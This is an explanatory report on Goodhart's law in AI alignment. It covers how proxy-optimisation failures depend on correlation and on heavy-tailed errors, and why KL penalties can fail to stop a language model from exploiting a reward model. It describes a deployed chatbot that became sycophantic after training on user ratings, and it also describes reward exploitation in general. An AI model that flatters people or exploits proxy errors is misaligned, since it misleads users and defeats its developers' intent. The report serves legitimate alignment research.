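# How closeness to human values changes the harm from optimising a proxy objective

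## What do closeness of values and Goodhart failure mean?

Nobody can write down everything that people want from an AI system, so developers train the system on a proxy, a score that usually goes up when the system does what people want. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that proxies tend to become unreliable when someone optimises hard for them. Its usual wording is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

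Something like this happened at OpenAI in April 2025. The company updated GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, partly by adding a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The updated model did well on most of the company's tests, and the small group of users who tried it early seemed to like it. But it also flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April, three days after the rollout finished. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresh data, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the new signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which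 had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback had probably made the shift worse.

Thumbs-up ratings are a crude proxy for what people want, and a better proxy might have failed less badly. Researchers disagree about whether, in general, strong optimisation of an AI's objective does less harm when that objective is close to human values. It seems natural to expect that a small mistake in the objective would do little harm, but the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky denied this in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He imagined a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, and so might replay one highly optimised experience until the end of time. Some of the confusion arises because researchers measure closeness in different ways and mean different things by failure.

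### The basic terms

The true value of an outcome (V) is its score according to human values, taken as given. The proxy objective, or proxy (U), is the score the AI optimises. The error (X) is the proxy minus the true value, so U = V + X. If an answer's true value is 6 out of 10 and its proxy score is 9, the error is +3. For many chatbots, the proxy is the score from a reward model, a network trained on human judgements to score the chatbot's outputs.

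Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. Two trains approach a junction, and an agent controls the two switches. People want both trains to go straight on, because turning slows them down. If both trains turn, they crash. The agent's proxy matches human values exactly, except in how it values the crash.

| Switch setting | True value | Proxy |
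|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The reference distribution is the spread of outcomes over which someone measures closeness, such as the answers that a language model gives before any tuning. Optimisation pressure is how strongly a process selects outcomes for a high proxy score. One way to apply it is to draw 1,000 answers from a model and keep the one with the highest score. Cross and colleagues illustrate another way, which multiplies each outcome's ordinary probability p(x) by e^(kU(x)), where U(x) is the outcome's proxy score, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. When k is zero, the probabilities stay the same. As k grows, probability shifts towards the outcomes with the highest proxy scores, until they have almost all of it.

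A Goodhart failure occurs when further selection for the proxy stops raising true value, or lowers it.

### Why optimisation finds the errors

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a goal. It builds on Scott Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), which uses basketball to illustrate the same four.

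- Regressional: selecting for a high proxy score also selects for a high error. Height helps in basketball, but the best player is usually not the tallest.
- Extremal: selection pushes outcomes into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. The tallest person on record, at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: someone raises the proxy by a route that does not pass through the goal, as when a teacher changes the marks on a test instead of teaching the material.
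- Adversarial: other people or systems, with goals of their own, exploit the fact that someone relies on the proxy. Aspiring professionals might lie about their height.

The regressional and extremal variants matter most for closeness because they need only an imperfect proxy and some selection, not tampering or bad faith. The regressional variant is also unavoidable, because any inexact proxy has some error and selection favours outcomes where that error is positive. Garrabrant considers it by far the most benign of the four, since the option with the highest proxy score is still the best bet, although this depends on how common very large errors are. The extremal variant is harder to predict. Manheim and Garrabrant trace it to two sources. Sometimes people fitted the proxy to a narrow range of cases, where a simple rule was accurate enough. In other cases the relationship between proxy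 and goal changes outside that range, as when the wind exceeds the speed an instrument can measure and its readings are too low.

Yudkowsky called the AI version of the problem Goodhart's Curse. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, has an entry titled *Goodhart's Curse*, which says that optimising a proxy U for true value V "seeks out upward divergence of U from V". This can happen without hostile intent because the AI looks for very high proxy scores, and options whose value the proxy overestimates are unusually likely to have them.

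The idea combines Goodhart's law with the optimiser's curse, a result from decision analysis about choosing between uncertain estimates. Suppose that five options are each worth $10, and estimates of their worth are typically off by $2. Another five each lose $20, and their estimates are typically off by $100. The estimates are as likely to be too low as too high, yet whoever picks the option with the highest estimate will probably pick one of the losing five. According to Arbital, the problem should grow with an AI's power, because a more capable system searches more options and can find smaller flaws. The same entry says that nobody had yet convincingly written out the exact conditions for the curse. It also gives a counterexample in which proxy and true value follow a joint bell curve, and picking the highest proxy score remains the best strategy.

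### Ways to measure closeness

The most familiar measure of closeness is correlation, which in this report always means the Pearson coefficient between proxy and true value over a stated reference distribution. It ranges from −1 to 1 and equals 1 when the two scores lie exactly on a rising straight line.

Another approach is to count disagreements. In one model, Cross and colleagues use the share of outcomes on which the proxy and true value differ at all, which is one in four for the railway. In another, they require only that the scores rarely differ by more than a set tolerance. Both versions limit how often the proxy is wrong, but not how large its errors can be.

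The largest error anywhere does limit that. A proxy has uniform closeness if its error is small for every possible outcome, including outcomes nobody has seen. The railway proxy fails this test because its error on the crash is 1.0, the largest possible. Uniform closeness is by far the hardest of these properties to check, because no sample of outcomes can establish it without further assumptions.

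Some authors instead compare what the two scores include and how they weight it. A subset proxy leaves out some of the things people value, as in Yudkowsky's example of a mind without boredom. A tradeoff proxy includes everything people value but weights it differently. If true value is 2a + b, then a alone is a subset proxy, and a + 2b is a tradeoff proxy.

Finally, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) measures closeness by mutual information, the number of bits a proxy reveals about what its designer wants. This sets a minimum on how much the designer must communicate, for example through human choices between pairs of outcomes. It is a looser notion of closeness than the others. Many bits may be necessary for safety, but they can't be sufficient, because a proxy that gave every outcome exactly minus its true value would contain complete information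 about human values, and maximising it would be a disaster.

The correlation between proxy and true value depends on how often each case occurs, as well as on the scores. In the railway example, it is about −0.13 if all four switch settings are equally common. If we instead assume, as Cross and colleagues do not, that crashes occur once in 1,000 cases and the other three settings are equally common, the correlation is 0.99. In records with no crashes, it would be 1. Each setting's scores are the same in all three calculations, and the crash always has the highest proxy score.

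Optimisation makes this worse, because it moves outcomes away from the sample used to measure the correlation. Garrabrant describes a case in which proxy and true value follow a correlated bell curve, except that no outcome can lie outside a large circle. Someone draws many points and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. At first, more draws bring higher proxy scores and higher true value. With enough draws, however, the boundary determines which point wins, and the winner lies near the point on the circle where the proxy is at its maximum and true value is zero.

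In other cases, the sample contains none of the troublesome outcomes. Smiles go with happiness in the world as it is, but they would not in a world with far more lifeless copies of people than actual people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore treats a positive correlation as limited evidence. The correlation describes observed outcomes, whereas an optimiser chooses between actions, and the action with the highest expected proxy score may not have the highest expected true value. The analysis adds that not every proxy becomes harmful under optimisation pressure.

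### Three grades of failure

Failures also differ in how bad they are. In a lost benefit, true value falls back to the level it would have had without optimisation, while in active harm it falls below that level. The worst outcome is the possible outcome with the lowest true value.

The railway can pass through all of these as optimisation pressure rises. The table below uses the version where crashes start at one in 1,000, which makes the correlation 0.99, and applies the e^(kU(x)) weighting.

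| Pressure (k) | Chance of a crash | Average true value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.67 | Starting level |
| 16 | 1.4% | 0.88 | Optimisation helps |
| 48 | 27% | 0.66 | Lost benefit |
| 60 | 55% | 0.41 | Active harm |
| 100 | 99% | 0.01 | Close to the worst outcome |

Someone who stopped at k = 16 would have concluded that the proxy worked well. The exact numbers depend on the assumed crash rate, and a different proxy with the same correlation might not behave this way.

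*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes "weak" Goodhart, where optimisation becomes useless, from "strong" Goodhart, where more of it lowers true value. These categories only roughly match lost benefit and active harm, because strong Goodhart concerns the direction of change. In the railway example, more pressure lowers true value just past k = 16, but people are still much better off there than at the start.

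The word "catastrophic" is more confusing because authors use it for different degrees of failure. Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, use it when very strong selection leaves expected true value no higher than it would be without selection, so the benefit of selecting is lost. They add that selection can't do worse than this on average if the proxy's error is independent of true value, but it can if the two are related.

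Cross and colleagues call a proxy catastrophic if unlimited optimisation drives expected true value to its minimum, whatever the starting distribution or optimiser. They also define partial versions, in which true value ends up at or below some chosen level.

Marklund and colleagues set a safety threshold between two baselines. The upper baseline is the best that an agent can do with no information about its surroundings or its designer's wishes, such as a robot with an untrained network that falls over and lies there. The lower baseline is the best average result of expertly optimising a score that has nothing to do with human values. Any result below the threshold counts as catastrophic, so a catastrophe is a form of active harm. They note that an agent could do much worse, for instance by maximising the opposite of its designer's wishes.

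These differences affect how to read the theorems. Even when catastrophe in Cross and colleagues' sense is ruled out, optimising the proxy could still do a great deal of active harm. A catastrophe in Thomas and Kwa's sense, however, may leave people no worse off than if they had picked an outcome at random.

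## How much does a higher correlation help in the simplest case?

In the simplest case, true value and error are jointly normal, meaning that each follows a bell curve and so does any weighted sum of the two, including the proxy. Arbital's counterexample to Goodhart's Curse has this form. When the proxy and true value are in standard units (standard deviations above or below their averages), their correlation (ρ) describes the whole relationship between them, even for extreme scores that nobody has seen.

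### Expected true value

Let u be the proxy score and v the true value of the same option, both in standard units. We can split v into a part that follows the proxy and a remainder r:

v = ρu + r

The remainder has no correlation with u, because subtracting ρu removes exactly the part of v that moves with u. With most distributions, two uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other in some other way. Jointly normal quantities can't, so r averages zero whatever the proxy score is. That leaves:

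expected v = ρ × u

Suppose an AI draws 1,000 options at random and takes the one with the highest proxy score. On average, the winner's proxy score is about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. With a million options, it is about 4.86. The winner's expected true value is this number multiplied by the correlation.

| Correlation | Best of 1,000 | Best of a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 2.43 |
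| 0.9 | 2.92 | 4.37 |
| 0.99 | 3.21 | 4.81 |
| 1 (choosing by true value) | 3.24 | 4.86 |

The benefit of optimisation is proportional to the correlation. A proxy with a correlation of 0.9 delivers 90% of the benefit people would get by choosing on true value, and one with 0.99 delivers 99%. A better proxy can also help more than a longer search. For example, choosing from 1,000 options with a correlation of 0.9 gives a better result than choosing from a million with a correlation of 0.5.

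As long as the correlation is positive, more selection never lowers expected true value. The returns diminish, though, and going from 1,000 options to a million raises the winner's score by only half. An individual winner can still be worse than the average option, but this becomes rarer with more selection. At a correlation of 0.5, the chance is about 3% for the best of 1,000 and about 0.3% for the best of a million.

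### The optimiser's curse

The winner is a good choice, but its true value is usually lower than its proxy score. Suppose that the error is independent of true value, that both average zero, and that true value has a standard deviation of 1. A correlation of 0.5 then means that proxy scores are twice as spread out as true values. The winner out of 1,000 has an average proxy score of 6.48 but an average true value of only 1.62, so on average three quarters of its score is error. That share is 19% at a correlation of 0.9, 2% at 0.99, and 1 − ρ² at any correlation ρ.

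This is the optimiser's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment even if each estimate is unbiased (right on average). In its basic example, three options all have a true value of zero, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the average disappointment is also 0.85. With ten options it rises to 1.54, according to figures reproduced in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019).

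Ben-Haim also gives a short proof that doesn't need bell curves. It compares the option someone picked with the option that is truly best. The picked option has an estimate at least as high, since that is why they picked it, and a true value no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the truly best option's. The truly best option is the same whatever the estimates are, so its overestimate averages zero, and the picked option's overestimate must average zero or more.

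Disappointment of this kind is not the same as harm. In the example with three equal options, the chooser expects too much but loses nothing by choosing the wrong one. When the options really differ, the chooser has more to lose but is also more likely to choose well. With true values of −1, 0 and 1, the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time, and the average disappointment falls to 0.54. (The original paper put it at 0.22, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007.)

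Errors that the options share also do less damage. If every estimate for an oil field relies on the same guess about how much oil is there, a bad guess moves all the estimates together. Smith and Winkler therefore expect positively correlated errors to reduce the disappointment, and negatively correlated ones to increase it.

### What Bayesian shrinkage corrects

Smith and Winkler recommend treating each estimate as noisy evidence. Before seeing any estimates, the chooser forms a prior, which is a view of how the true values are spread, and then uses Bayes' rule to combine it with the estimates. This pulls high estimates down towards the prior average, especially the noisiest ones. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a walk-through of their paper, shows that the average disappointment is then exactly zero if the prior is right.

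In the normal case with independent error, shrinkage multiplies every proxy score by ρ². At a correlation of 0.5, this corrects the winner's score from 6.48 to 1.62, its expected true value. But shrinkage adds no information about human values, and multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged, so the AI picks the same option as before. People still get an expected 1.62, compared with the 3.24 they would get by choosing on true value.

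Shrinking estimates toward a prior mean can improve the choice when some estimates are noisier than others. A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box has a reliable label that reads 50. The labels on the other nine are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest reads 60. All nine hold 45 coins, so choosing the highest label yields five fewer coins than choosing the reliable one. The nine noisy labels average about 49 and vary barely more than the dice alone would cause. Treating that average as the prior mean lowers the estimate for the box labelled 60 to about 49, which makes the reliable box the better choice.

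The difficulty is finding the right prior. Ben-Haim raises this objection, asking where the probability distributions are supposed to come from. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* points out that people's priors will generally be too wide because they are unsure about the true values, so they will shrink their estimates too little and still be disappointed on average.

The same walk-through describes how to correct the forecast without a prior, by getting two independent estimates of each option, choosing with one and predicting the result with the other. If the second estimate is unbiased, the prediction is right on average, because the selection didn't favour errors in that estimate. For an AI's proxy, this would require a second measure of true value whose errors are independent of those in the first, so two reward models trained on the same mistaken human judgements would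 not be enough.

### Why the tails come apart

The option with the highest proxy score is often not the one with the highest true value. At any correlation below 1, the more options there are, the less likely the two are to be the same. For example, *Why the tails come apart* (2015) points out that the tennis players with the fastest serves on record are very good but aren't the best players of their time.

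The essay argues that the player with the fastest serve may not be the best player even if a fast serve never harms the rest of their game, though it accepts that such tradeoffs are probably common. On a scatter plot, two correlated scores form a tilted ellipse. Because the ellipse is rounded at the end, its furthest point to the right is not its highest point.

The essay also gives a toy model in which wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent and normally distributed. Suppose 10 people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence. About 500 should be three standard deviations above average. The 10 will mostly be near average in conscientiousness, since there are too few of them to expect an extreme case. Among the 500, however, someone is likely to be at least two standard deviations above average in conscientiousness. That person's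 traits add up to at least five, compared with four for someone in the group of 10 with average conscientiousness.

If intelligence is the proxy and wealth is the goal, the most intelligent person is therefore probably not the richest. Choosing that person still gives the highest expected wealth, because the average member of the group of 10 is richer than the average member of the group of 500, and intelligence alone can't identify the unusually conscientious people in the larger group.

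Manheim and Garrabrant use "tails come apart" as another name for regressional Goodhart. In standard units, the gap between the proxy score u and expected true value is (1 − ρ)u, so it grows as selection gets stronger. At a correlation of 0.9, the gap is 0.32 for the best of 1,000 and 0.49 for the best of a million. Expected true value rises much more over the same range, from 2.92 to 4.37.

### Correlation among the selected outcomes

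Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study what happens when the error can depend on true value. They write the goal as G, the proxy metric as M, and the discrepancy as ξ. They state the model both as G = M + ξ and as M = G + ξ, but their results use the second version, which is the same as U = V + X.

In the case where V and X are jointly normal with means of zero, let a be the variance of true value, b the variance of the error, and c the covariance between them. A variance is a squared standard deviation, and c is positive when true value and error tend to rise together. Majka and El-Mhamdi keep only outcomes whose proxy score exceeds a threshold m, and then raise the threshold without limit. For large m, they find:

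expected V, given U > m ≈ m(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

correlation of V and U, given U > m ≈ (a + c)√(a + b + 2c) / (m√(ab − c²))

Because the threshold multiplies the first expression and divides the second, stronger selection raises expected true value without limit while the correlation among the surviving outcomes tends to zero. In standard units, with a threshold of z, the formulas reduce to ρz and ρ / (z√(1 − ρ²)). The first is the familiar rule that expected true value is the correlation times the proxy score.

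The table below shows both effects for a proxy that starts with a correlation of 0.9. It uses exact values for the normal distribution because the approximation for the correlation is poor at moderate thresholds. The true values in the table are averages over everything above the threshold, so they differ slightly from the best-of-1,000 and best-of-a-million figures above.

| Outcomes kept, by proxy score | Average true value | Correlation among them |
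|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0.90 |
| Top 1 in 10 | 1.58 | 0.65 |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 3.03 | 0.47 |
| Top 1 in a million | 4.45 | 0.36 |

The correlation falls because the surviving outcomes have nearly the same proxy score, while the remainder r, the part of true value that the proxy doesn't track, varies as much among them as it did in the whole population. Small differences in proxy score are therefore little help in finding the best outcome. Similarly, height may be a poor guide to who is the better player in professional basketball, because nearly everyone is already tall.

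But however high the threshold, one more standard deviation of proxy score still adds ρ standard deviations of expected true value. The correlation among the survivors doesn't measure this gain, or how good the survivors are as a group. A correlation near zero in the tail would be a warning sign if expected true value had also stopped rising, but the correlation alone can't show that it has.

Majka and El-Mhamdi call this combination "benign" Goodhart and distinguish it from three other outcomes of unlimited selection.

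| Class | Correlation in the tail | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum |
| Benign | Tends to zero | Approaches its maximum |
| Weak | Any | Stays below a level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Any | Approaches its minimum |

In the normal case, "maximum" means that expected true value grows without limit. The definitions of "no Goodhart" and "benign" overlap as worded, because a correlation can stay positive at every threshold and still tend to zero, as it does here.

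The labels "weak" and "strong" also differ from earlier usage. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses "weak" when over-optimising is useless and "strong" when it is harmful, much as *Take Goodhart Seriously* does. Under the 2025 definitions, a weak case could level off far above where it started, which would still be a large benefit. A strong case ends at the worst outcome, not just a harmful one.

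Majka and El-Mhamdi report that a negative covariance between true value and error improves expected true value, but this compares outcomes at the same raw proxy score. At the same optimisation pressure, the effect can reverse. Suppose that true value has a variance of 1 and the error has a variance of 0.5. Each extra point of proxy score raises expected true value by 0.78 points if the covariance is −0.3, and by 0.62 if it is +0.3. But the negative covariance also narrows the spread of proxy scores, so high scores are harder to find. The option with the highest proxy score out of 1,000 has an expected true value of 2.39 with the negative covariance and 2.91 with the positive one. Correlation with true value ranks the two proxies correctly, at 0.74 for the negative covariance and 0.90 for the positive one.

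The benign result requires that a + c is positive, or equivalently that the proxy and true value are positively correlated. Majka and El-Mhamdi ensure this by assuming that true value varies more than the error does. If the error varies more and is strongly negatively correlated with true value, the proxy can be too, and selection then does harm from the start. With a positive correlation between proxy and true value, the normal case stays benign at every level of optimisation pressure, whereas their example with a heavy-tailed error ends in strong Goodhart.

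## What changes when very large errors are more common?

In the normal case, selection stays useful because very large errors are extremely rare. Extreme values are more common in many real quantities. Financial returns, for example, include extreme gains and losses far more often than a normal distribution would predict. If a proxy's errors are like this, hard selection for a high proxy score can find large errors and little else, even when the proxy correlates very strongly with true value.

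### Light and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution describes how quickly extreme values become rare. In a light-tailed distribution, their probability falls at least exponentially, so each equal step outwards cuts the remaining probability by at least some fixed factor. In a heavy-tailed distribution, it falls more slowly. The three distributions below all have an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1.

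| Distribution | Chance of exceeding 3 | Chance of exceeding 5 | Chance of exceeding 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 in 740 | 1 in 3.5 million | About 1 in 10²³ |
| Laplace | 1 in 140 | 1 in 2,400 | 1 in 2.8 million |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 1 in 140 | 1 in 620 | 1 in 4,800 |

The Laplace distribution only just counts as light-tailed, because its tails fall at exactly an exponential rate. The Student-t and log-normal distributions are heavy-tailed. The Student-t looks like a bell curve near the middle, but its tails follow a power law. With 3 degrees of freedom, doubling an already large value makes it only about eight times as rare.

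The tails of the distributions determine how a very high proxy score is likely to arise. Suppose true value and error each have a standard deviation of 1 and add up to a proxy score of 10. If both are normal, an even split of 5 and 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as a true value of 0 and an error of 10. If both follow the Student-t distribution in the table, the 0 and 10 split is about 45 times as likely as the even one, and one of the two quantities supplies nearly all of the score. If only the error is heavy-tailed, the error almost always supplies nearly all of it.

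### When selection stops helping

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* builds on this contrast, again treating optimisation as an ever-higher threshold for the proxy score. Its technical sequel, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, proves that expected true value returns to its unoptimised level under four conditions:

- True value and error are independent.
- True value has a finite average.
- The error is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. It means that when two independent errors have a very large sum, one of them almost always accounts for it.
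- True value has a sufficiently lighter tail than the error. Formally, t^p × P(V > t) / P(X > t) must tend to zero for some p greater than 1.

A normal true value with an independent Student-t error meets all four.

Two outcomes with true values of 0 and 1 show why the result holds. If the threshold is 100, the first needs an error above 100 to pass and the second needs one above 99. With a Student-t error, the second is only about 3% more likely to pass, so selection barely favours the better outcome. With a normal error that has a standard deviation of 1, the second is more than 10⁴³ times as likely to pass. The sequel proves that expected true value rises without limit as the threshold rises if the error is still independent of true value, the error's tail falls faster than any exponential, as a normal tail does, and true value has no upper limit.

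An error with an exponential tail lies between these cases. El-Mhamdi and Hoang study a proxy that adds an exponentially distributed error to a true value spread evenly between 0 and 1. Once the threshold is above 1, raising it further reduces the chance of passing by the same factor for every true value, so the distribution of true values among the options that pass stops changing. If the average error is 0.1, the expected true value levels off at about 0.90.

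Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give a general rule for independent errors when true value has an upper and a lower limit. Let λ be the rate at which the logarithm of the error's probability density falls far out in the tail. Under extreme selection:

expected V → average of V·e^(λV) / average of e^(λV)

For a normal error, λ grows without limit and expected true value approaches its maximum. For an error with an exponential tail, λ is a positive number and expected true value levels off. For a Student-t error, λ is zero, the weights are all equal, and expected true value returns to its starting average.

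When true value is also heavy-tailed, the relative thickness of the two tails matters. If the tail of true value is sufficiently heavier than the error's, extreme proxy scores come from extreme true values rather than from extreme errors, and optimising the proxy works very well.

Independence also means that selection can't do worse here, on average, than picking at random. If the error is fixed at any number x, an outcome passes the threshold t when its true value is at least t − x, and the average of the true values above a cut-off can't be lower than the average of all of them. This holds for every x, so it also holds on average. Heavy-tailed independent error can therefore take away the benefit of selection, but it doesn't cause active harm.

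### Why a high correlation doesn't prevent this

Correlation depends on the variance of the error, and a few enormous errors can contribute little to that variance. Suppose true value is standard normal and the error is an independent Student-t variable with 3 degrees of freedom, scaled to a variance of 0.01. The correlation between proxy and true value is then about 0.995.

For large x, the chance of an error above x is roughly 0.21σ³/x³, where σ is the error's standard deviation, here 0.1. At x = 4.6, this is about 2 in a million, which matches the chance of a true value above 4.6. Beyond that point, high scores come mainly from errors.

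| Proxy score above | Share of outcomes | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 700 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 1 in 25,000 | 3.7 |
| 4.6 | 1 in 180,000 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1 in 380,000 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 1 in 840,000 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1 in 4.4 million | 0.3 |

The proxy works very well until selection reaches about 1 in 25,000, but most of the benefit disappears by the time selection is another 35 times stricter. At 1 in 840,000, a proxy with a correlation of only 0.5 and normally distributed error would give an average true value of about 2.5, four times as much as this proxy gives.

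Cutting the error's variance to 0.0001 raises the correlation to about 0.99995 and makes errors of any given large size 1,000 times rarer. The crossover moves to a proxy score of about 6, which only 1 outcome in 460 million exceeds. At a score of 7, which 1 in 1.4 billion exceeds, the average true value has fallen to about 0.5. The closer proxy can therefore withstand about 2,500 times as much selection, but it eventually fails in the same way. It may still be good enough if nobody ever selects that hard.

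Simulations by Gui and colleagues show the same pattern. They gave true value a fixed range, tried six levels of correlation and picked the option with the highest proxy score from up to 512. With Student-t errors of 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, true value eventually fell at all six correlations, but the fall was later and smaller when correlation was higher. With 30 degrees of freedom, they saw no fall. In theory one must come eventually, but the tail is so close to normal that 512 options are too few to reveal it.

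The delay also depends on the tail of true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider a true value spread evenly from 0 to 1 with a power-law error. They propose a rule of thumb for this case, which is that the correlation among the selected outcomes may turn negative once the selected share falls to about:

√(1/ρ² − 1)

This is nearly half of all outcomes at a correlation of 0.9, the top 14% at 0.99, and the top 1% at 0.99995. The correlation turns negative above the threshold because outcomes with low true values need bigger errors to pass it, and bigger power-law errors tend to overshoot it by more.

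These figures measure something different from the 1 in 460 million above, so they are less alarming than the comparison suggests. At a correlation of 0.99995, the top 1% would still have an average true value of about 0.99, close to the maximum. The rule estimates when the proxy stops being useful for choosing among the remaining outcomes, and serious losses come only with stricter selection. The ceiling on true value also makes the proxy stop being useful sooner, because an outcome can get a very high proxy score only through a large error. In another of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, true value also follows a power law, but with a lighter tail than the error's. The error's standard deviation there is 1/256 of true value's, so their rule of thumb would suggest trouble at about 1 in 256, but the correlation turns clearly negative only at about 1 in 4 million.

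### Why staying close to the original model may not help

When developers train a language model on a reward model's scores, they often penalise it for moving too far from the original model. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = sum over outputs of P(x) × log(P(x)/Q(x))

Here Q(x) is the original model's probability of producing output x, and P(x) is the new model's. The divergence is zero if the two models are identical and grows as the new model favours outputs that the original rarely produced. Training then tries to maximise the average proxy score minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

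*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail when the original model's proxy scores are heavy-tailed. For any target score and any KL limit above zero, there is a new model that reaches the score and stays within the limit.

A model can raise its average score a lot with very little KL divergence by making enormous scores slightly less rare. Suppose that the original model's scores follow the Student-t distribution from the first table, and that a new model behaves almost exactly like it, except that 1 answer in 100,000 scores above a million. This raises the average score by about 15 standard deviations, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0003 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the scores were normal, the same increase would require at least 112.5 nats. Making the high-scoring answers rarer and their scores even higher can bring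 the KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

Meanwhile, despite the huge proxy score, the answers are hardly better or worse than the original model's. Kwa and colleagues also prove that the average of a light-tailed quantity can't change much when the KL divergence is small. If true value is normally distributed, a divergence of 0.0003 nats can change its average by at most about 0.025 standard deviations in either direction. As with the threshold results, people miss out on a benefit rather than being actively harmed.

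The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary penalty, the proxy score and the KL divergence would more likely both grow, which could allow true value to rise. They consider failure more likely when developers hold the KL divergence near a fixed target. Training can then reach that target through better answers or through exploits that earn extreme scores. Once the average score is large, more severe exploits can raise it further with little extra KL divergence, and quality may fall back towards its original level.

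If error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, the penalty works much better. As β shrinks towards zero, the expected true value of the best model for the penalised objective rises without limit.

Developers could also cap the reward or use a different penalty. A cap prevents the proxy's average from growing without limit, as it does in the theorem, but it can introduce other errors. For example, Kwa and colleagues note that a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to distinguish a huge loss from an even larger one. A cap also doesn't prevent every Goodhart failure, since the railway proxy never exceeds 1 and still leads to a crash.

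*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing KL with Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in the probability of rare outputs much more heavily. In the example above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 20 nats, compared with 0.0003 for KL, and it grows as the exploit becomes more extreme. The paper's guarantees cover heavy tails that fall like e^(−x^θ), with θ between 0 and 1. They don't cover power laws, although the penalty also works in this power-law example. Limiting the proxy score still doesn't ensure that the remaining gains are real improvements.

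### Measuring the tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues also checked whether the scores of two open reward models have heavy tails. The scores of the small model, based on Pythia 1.4B, looked roughly normal on random strings of text. The scores of the medium model, Starling 7B-alpha, were ambiguous on 30,000 random strings, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. But Starling's scores looked approximately normal on 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, a more realistic starting point.

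Random samples rarely reach the far tail, so the team also used a search method designed for attacking language models to look for texts with very high scores. The best text it found was of little use as an exploit. Llama was so unlikely to write it that a model producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama, while gaining less than 0.03 points of average reward. Ordinary selection could gain far more at the same KL divergence.

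This is fairly good evidence that these two reward models don't allow the easy exploits in the theorem, at least in the texts the team searched. It is weaker evidence about their errors, because the tests measured proxy scores, and a light-tailed proxy only suggests that the error is light-tailed. The sample could also be too small to reveal a heavy tail. In the Student-t example with a correlation of 0.995, errors start to dominate at about 1 in 180,000, so a sample of 16,000 proxy scores would usually look normal. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't search all possible texts and that future reward models may have heavier tails.

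*Best-of-Tails* (2026) proposes estimating the tail of the reward scores separately for each prompt and using that estimate to adjust how strongly to select for high scores. This method needs no human judgements of true value, but without them it can't distinguish high scores caused by good answers from those caused by large errors.

### When the error depends on true value

The guarantee against active harm requires independence, and *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* acknowledges that this strong assumption fails in practice. For instance, more complicated plans are likely to have both larger effects and larger errors in people's ratings of them. Dependence can also help, because some very good work, such as a formal mathematical proof, is unusually easy to check.

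Kwa and colleagues show in a footnote that even a light-tailed error can limit the benefit of selection if it isn't independent of true value. In their example, true value is standard normal. When it lies between −1 and 1, the error is normal with mean 0 and a variance of 4, and otherwise there is no error. The error therefore averages zero at every level of true value. But a proxy score above 6 requires either a true value above 6, which happens about once in a billion cases, or a true value between −1 and 1 with a large error, which happens about once in 800. Expected true value therefore can't rise above 1, however strong the selection. The footnote gives the limit as 0, but it is 1, because outcomes near the top of the middle range need the smallest errors to reach a high score. People still gain from selection, but much less than they would with an independent normal error.

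If the errors are largest for bad outcomes, optimising the proxy causes active harm. Gui and colleagues prove that when the error is normal but its spread depends on true value, extreme selection drives expected true value towards the level where the spread is greatest, because a larger spread does more to produce very high scores than a higher true value does. They simulated this with a true value that averaged zero and errors widest at the bottom of its range. In four of six simulations, true value rose and then fell as selection strengthened, in one case to below the level of random choice. One of the failing proxies had a rank accuracy of 0.83, a measure of how well it ordered the options overall.

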